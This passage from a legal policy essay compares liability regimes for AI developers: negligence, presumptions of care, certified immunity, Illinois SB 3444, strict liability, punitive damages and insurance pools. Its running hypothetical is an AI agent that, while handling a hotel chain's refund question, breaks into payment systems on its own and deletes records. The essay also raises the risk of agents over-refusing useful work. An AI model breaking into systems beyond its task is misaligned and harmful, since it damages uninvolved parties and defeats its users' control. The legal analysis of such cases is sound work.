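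The presumption would be much stronger if the statute required "clear and convincing" evidence to overcome it. A jury that thought the developer was probably but not clearly negligent would then have to rule for the developer. The presumption could also cancel the inference that Ramakrishnan wants juries to draw, in which case victims who knew only that the agent broke in would lose. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* offers such a presumption as an alternative to immunity but does not specify how much evidence would rebut it.

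The timing of the rebuttal matters as much as the amount of evidence required. If the victims had to rebut the presumption before discovery, they would need a document that only the developer had, so the developer would win. The next developer would learn to follow its protocol and to settle by phone any disagreements about testing, so that there was no written record of them.

### Immunity for a certified developer

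If one of Ball's private certifiers had approved this developer without requiring the skipped test, the developer would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of its model.

Ball's proposal does not directly address an agent that goes wrong during a legitimate task. The hotel chain asked a sensible question about refunds, and the agent committed the break-in on its own. The proposal's exception for a developer's own use of a model does not clearly apply, because this agent was working for a customer. The most natural reading is that immunity does not apply because no one misused the agent, so the payment companies can sue for negligence.

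The developer would try to have the accident classed as misuse, perhaps by arguing that the hotel chain broke the terms of service when it let the agent work without supervision. If courts accepted this argument, developers could widen their immunity by writing strict terms that customers routinely ignore. Legislators could prevent this by defining misuse as deliberate wrongdoing by the user.

The main evidence of misuse would be the agent's logs and the hotel chain's instructions. Even if the court found misuse, the victims could defeat the immunity by proving gross negligence, though rejecting one optional test probably would not qualify. Other developers would learn that certification protects them from liability for crimes their customers commit, but not for those their agents commit unprompted. That division is reasonable as long as courts can tell the two apart.

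### Immunity under SB 3444

The stalled Illinois bill, SB 3444, would grant immunity for this kind of accident only if "damages to rights in property" reached $1 billion and the agent acted without meaningful human intervention. The developer would therefore benefit from arguing that its agent, acting alone, committed a crime that caused at least $1 billion in damage, while the victims would benefit from arguing that the damage was less than $1 billion or that the hotel chain was in charge.

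The Illinois bill does not specify which losses count. If only the cost of restoring the records counts, the damage is $800 million and ordinary negligence law applies. If the payment companies' lost revenue also counts, the damage is $1.8 billion and the developer may be immune. The hotel chain's request is probably not meaningful intervention in the break-in, but the bill does not define that phrase either.

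If the immunity applies, the developer can prove most of its defense with its published documents and testing records. That leaves whether it caused the harm recklessly, and the bill does not specify who has to prove this. A court might put the burden on the developer because the developer is claiming an exemption, or it might require the victims to allege recklessness in their complaint, before they have seen any of the developer's internal messages.

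The outcome could depend on how the employee worded the proposal. Rejecting a proposal that said "We should check whether it breaks into other systems" looks careless at worst, but releasing the agent after being told "It broke into another system twice last week" looks reckless, because the developer knew of the danger. On the facts as given, the developer would probably keep its immunity and the victims would bear the entire $3 billion. Other developers would learn to promise few tests and to avoid extra ones that might reveal a danger.

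### Strict liability under the model bill

Under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, the victims would have to show that the defendant is a frontier developer, that its model caused the harm, and that the harm was large enough. The agent's logs and the payment companies' records would provide most of the evidence. The victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless, so the skipped test would matter only if they also sought punitive damages.

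The $1 billion property threshold raises the same question as in Illinois, except that the victims now want the figure to be high. They could also claim under Tsalidis for significant disruption of critical infrastructure, which probably includes payment networks. The developer would then be liable for "all catastrophic harm", which might include the shops' lost sales. But the bill does not state whether it overrides the usual limits on claims for financial loss, or whether a payment company's weak security would reduce its award. If courts interpret the bill in the victims' favor, the developer pays the full $3 billion.

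Weil's central argument in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) is that developers should bear the cost of the risks they create. Weil rejects the view that liability should merely fill gaps until regulators act. A negligence claim depends on identifying a specific precaution that the developer should have taken. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil thinks negligence law fails when a model does something that current science can't predict or prevent. If no employee had thought of the test, the payment companies would have trouble naming the precaution.

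Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a product can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury could similarly find that this agent was too unpredictable to release. That answers Weil's argument when the known risk clearly outweighs the benefits. But if releasing the agent was reasonable on balance, the payment companies would be compensated under strict liability and not under this theory.

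The next developer learns that no document will protect it from liability. That gives it a reason to think of the skipped test on its own, and also a reason to keep its agents away from payment work.

Small changes to the facts would alter the results considerably.

| Rule | Case as described | Employee had seen the agent break into a system | Hotel chain ordered the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Uncertain; developer pays up to $1.8 billion | Payment companies probably win, perhaps with punitive damages | Hotel chain liable; developer liable if it should have prevented the misuse |
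| Presumption of care | Similar, if victims can get the developer's files in time | Payment companies probably win with the same files | Harder for victims than ordinary negligence |
| Certified immunity | Immunity probably does not apply | Immunity probably does not apply | Developer immune unless grossly negligent |
| SB 3444 | Developer probably immune if the damage counts as $1 billion or more | Immunity probably lost | No immunity; ordinary negligence applies |
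| Model strict-liability bill | Developer pays up to $3 billion | Developer also risks punitive damages | Developer probably still liable |

### Harms too large to collect

The developer in this case can pay the damages, but the same agent might have brought down the whole payment system. Suppose each release carried a 1-in-100 chance of the $3 billion accident and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $500 billion one. After the larger accident, victims could collect only the developer's $40 billion, so the damages it faces would exclude the other $460 billion.

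Weil would have courts charge the developer for the larger risk when the smaller accident happens. The uncollectible part of that risk has an expected cost of $460 billion divided by 10,000, or $46 million per release. Because a court could charge for it in only one release out of a hundred, it would multiply that amount by 100 and add $4.6 billion in punitive damages to the $3 billion in compensation. The developer can pay the total of $7.6 billion, so the prospect of owing it would give the developer a reason to prevent a disaster it could not fully pay for.

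The charge would be hard to calculate because nobody knows the probability of the larger accident. It would also change the purpose of punitive damages, which courts usually reserve for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* suggests legislation that would, among other things, announce in advance that strict liability and punitive damages are available and put part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund.

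Developers could also prevent only the accidents that trigger the charge. This developer might stop its agents from deleting financial records but leave them just as likely to break into other systems. Weil accepts this objection in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and would tie punitive damages closely to how much preventing the smaller harm also reduces the larger risk. Weil also concedes that liability is unlikely to be a sufficient deterrent if no smaller accident would come before a disaster.

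### Innovation and the customer's share of the blame

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability, which is similar to Ball's, is that a developer earns only part of the benefits of its model. If the developer has to pay for every accident, however careful it was, it may make the agent refuse useful work. Weil would have the government subsidize the benefits, but Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about any particular task. For example, a grant for AI research would not make the developer more willing to let its agent handle payments.

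This argument is strong against strict liability for everyday harms but weaker against a bill limited to catastrophes. Refusing to answer a medical question or fix a payment would usually do nothing to prevent a billion-dollar loss. Tasks that could cause such a loss deserve more caution, although developers might still be too cautious with tools that help companies defend their systems.

In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) responds to Kevin Frazier, a law scholar who fears that differing state liability rules would hold back innovation and hurt smaller developers. The model bill avoids much of the harm to smaller developers by covering only companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would not prevent states from adopting different rules.

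Strict liability can also put too much blame on the developer. Suppose the hotel chain had switched off a setting that required a person to approve each login. Under ordinary negligence, a jury might assign 70 percent of the blame to the developer, 20 percent to the hotel chain and 10 percent to the payment companies for weak security. The developer would owe $1.26 billion of the $1.8 billion claim, and the hotel chain would owe $360 million. If the hotel chain couldn't pay its share, some states would make the developer cover it, while others would leave the payment companies without that money.

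There is precedent for holding a business responsible for the AI system it uses. Haykel describes a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving passenger the wrong rules for a discounted fare. In 2024, a tribunal held the airline responsible because the chatbot was part of its website.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that carelessly retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and doubts that any court would blame the developer for the resulting errors. Under the model bill, however, the developer would be strictly liable if the harm was catastrophic, and the university would normally be exempt. Victims could still sue the university for negligence under ordinary law. The bill's supporters can fairly argue that customers have limited ability to test a frontier model, but that argument is weak when the customer changed the model or switched off a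 safeguard.

### What lawsuits cannot do

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to the alternatives but does not think any liability rule is enough, partly because all of them discourage developers from looking for dangers. Strict liability reduces part of this problem but makes another part worse. For example, victims would find it harder to identify the model behind a cyberattack if the developer had released its weights publicly instead of running it on its own servers, where it could keep logs. Being hard to trace would help the developer under strict liability, whereas under negligence, choosing the riskier kind of release might itself look careless.

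A developer facing ruin may also become more dangerous. If this accident had cost $100 billion, the developer could expect to lose everything. While the case was pending, it might rush out a riskier model in the hope of earning enough to survive, since it would have nothing more to lose from a second disaster.

In 2024, Ramakrishnan argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. By 2026, he thought that highly dangerous capabilities were emerging and that the government or independent experts needed the power to check developers' work before anyone was hurt. In the payment case, an examiner could have ordered the skipped test.

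### Insurance and the nuclear model

The model bill does not require developers to carry insurance or to hold enough assets to pay a judgment, although the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that a catastrophe could be too large for any victim, customer or insurer to absorb.

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes coverage requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. An agent that can break into payment systems would need more coverage than one that writes advertisements. Insurers might also require the skipped test before selling a policy. But Ramakrishnan warns that the range of possible misuse is too wide to insure easily.

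Liability insurance pays only when the insured company is liable. If SB 3444 protected the developer, the victims would get nothing from the developer's insurer. To combine immunity with compensation, legislators would need a no-fault fund like the one for vaccine injuries. Haykel calls this the "net", in contrast to the "stick" of liability and the "carrot" of immunity. A fund could pay the shops quickly, but it would deter carelessness only if careless developers had to contribute more.

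Congress combined several of these ideas for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Operators buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, they all contribute to a shared pool. Kierans and colleagues explain that the law caps liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Victims can expect quick payment up to the cap, but the damage may far exceed it.

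Suppose five AI developers had a similar arrangement. The responsible developer's insurer might pay the first $500 million of the $3 billion, and each of the five would contribute $500 million toward the rest. The victims would recover everything, but the other four developers would pay $2 billion for an accident they had not caused. Each developer would therefore have less reason to be careful and more reason to inspect the others. Requiring larger contributions from developers with poor safety records would restore some of the incentive to be careful.

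Kierans and colleagues suggest that a liability cap could similarly persuade AI developers to accept federal certification. They note that nuclear operators remain liable when poor security lets outsiders cause harm. Under a cap on these terms, unlike under Ball's immunity, victims of misuse could still collect from a developer with weak safeguards.

### Designs between immunity and full liability

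A safe harbor could protect a developer from punitive damages only, as American law already does for employers that make good-faith efforts to prevent discrimination. In the payment case, the developer would still owe compensation if it was negligent, but a jury could not award punitive damages for an honest mistake. Liability would keep most of its deterrent effect as long as the developer could pay the compensation. Legislators who also wanted Weil's charge for uncollectible risks would have to exempt it from the protection, because it does not depend on bad faith.

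Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider the opposite approach, increasing liability for developers that avoid finding out about dangers. A developer that harmed someone could owe extra damages if it had not looked for such incidents and disclosed them, or had not hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, its executives could be personally liable if a comparable developer had used a precaution that might have prevented the harm. If a competitor ran the skipped test, the manager's bosses would have a strong personal reason to run it too. This rule would not cover a precaution that every developer had neglected.

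Legislators could also withdraw protection from a developer that ignored a known warning. They would have to decide whether the employee's proposal was a warning or just an idea, and a developer could avoid the question by discouraging such proposals. A better rule would require developers to record every proposed safety test and answer each one in writing, with a reason based on cost or risk. A developer would lose protection if the record was missing or if its only reason was that the protocol did not require the test. The developer in this case would lose its safe harbor, but the payment companies would still have to prove negligence. A developer that had rejected the test because it had already run a better one would keep its protection.
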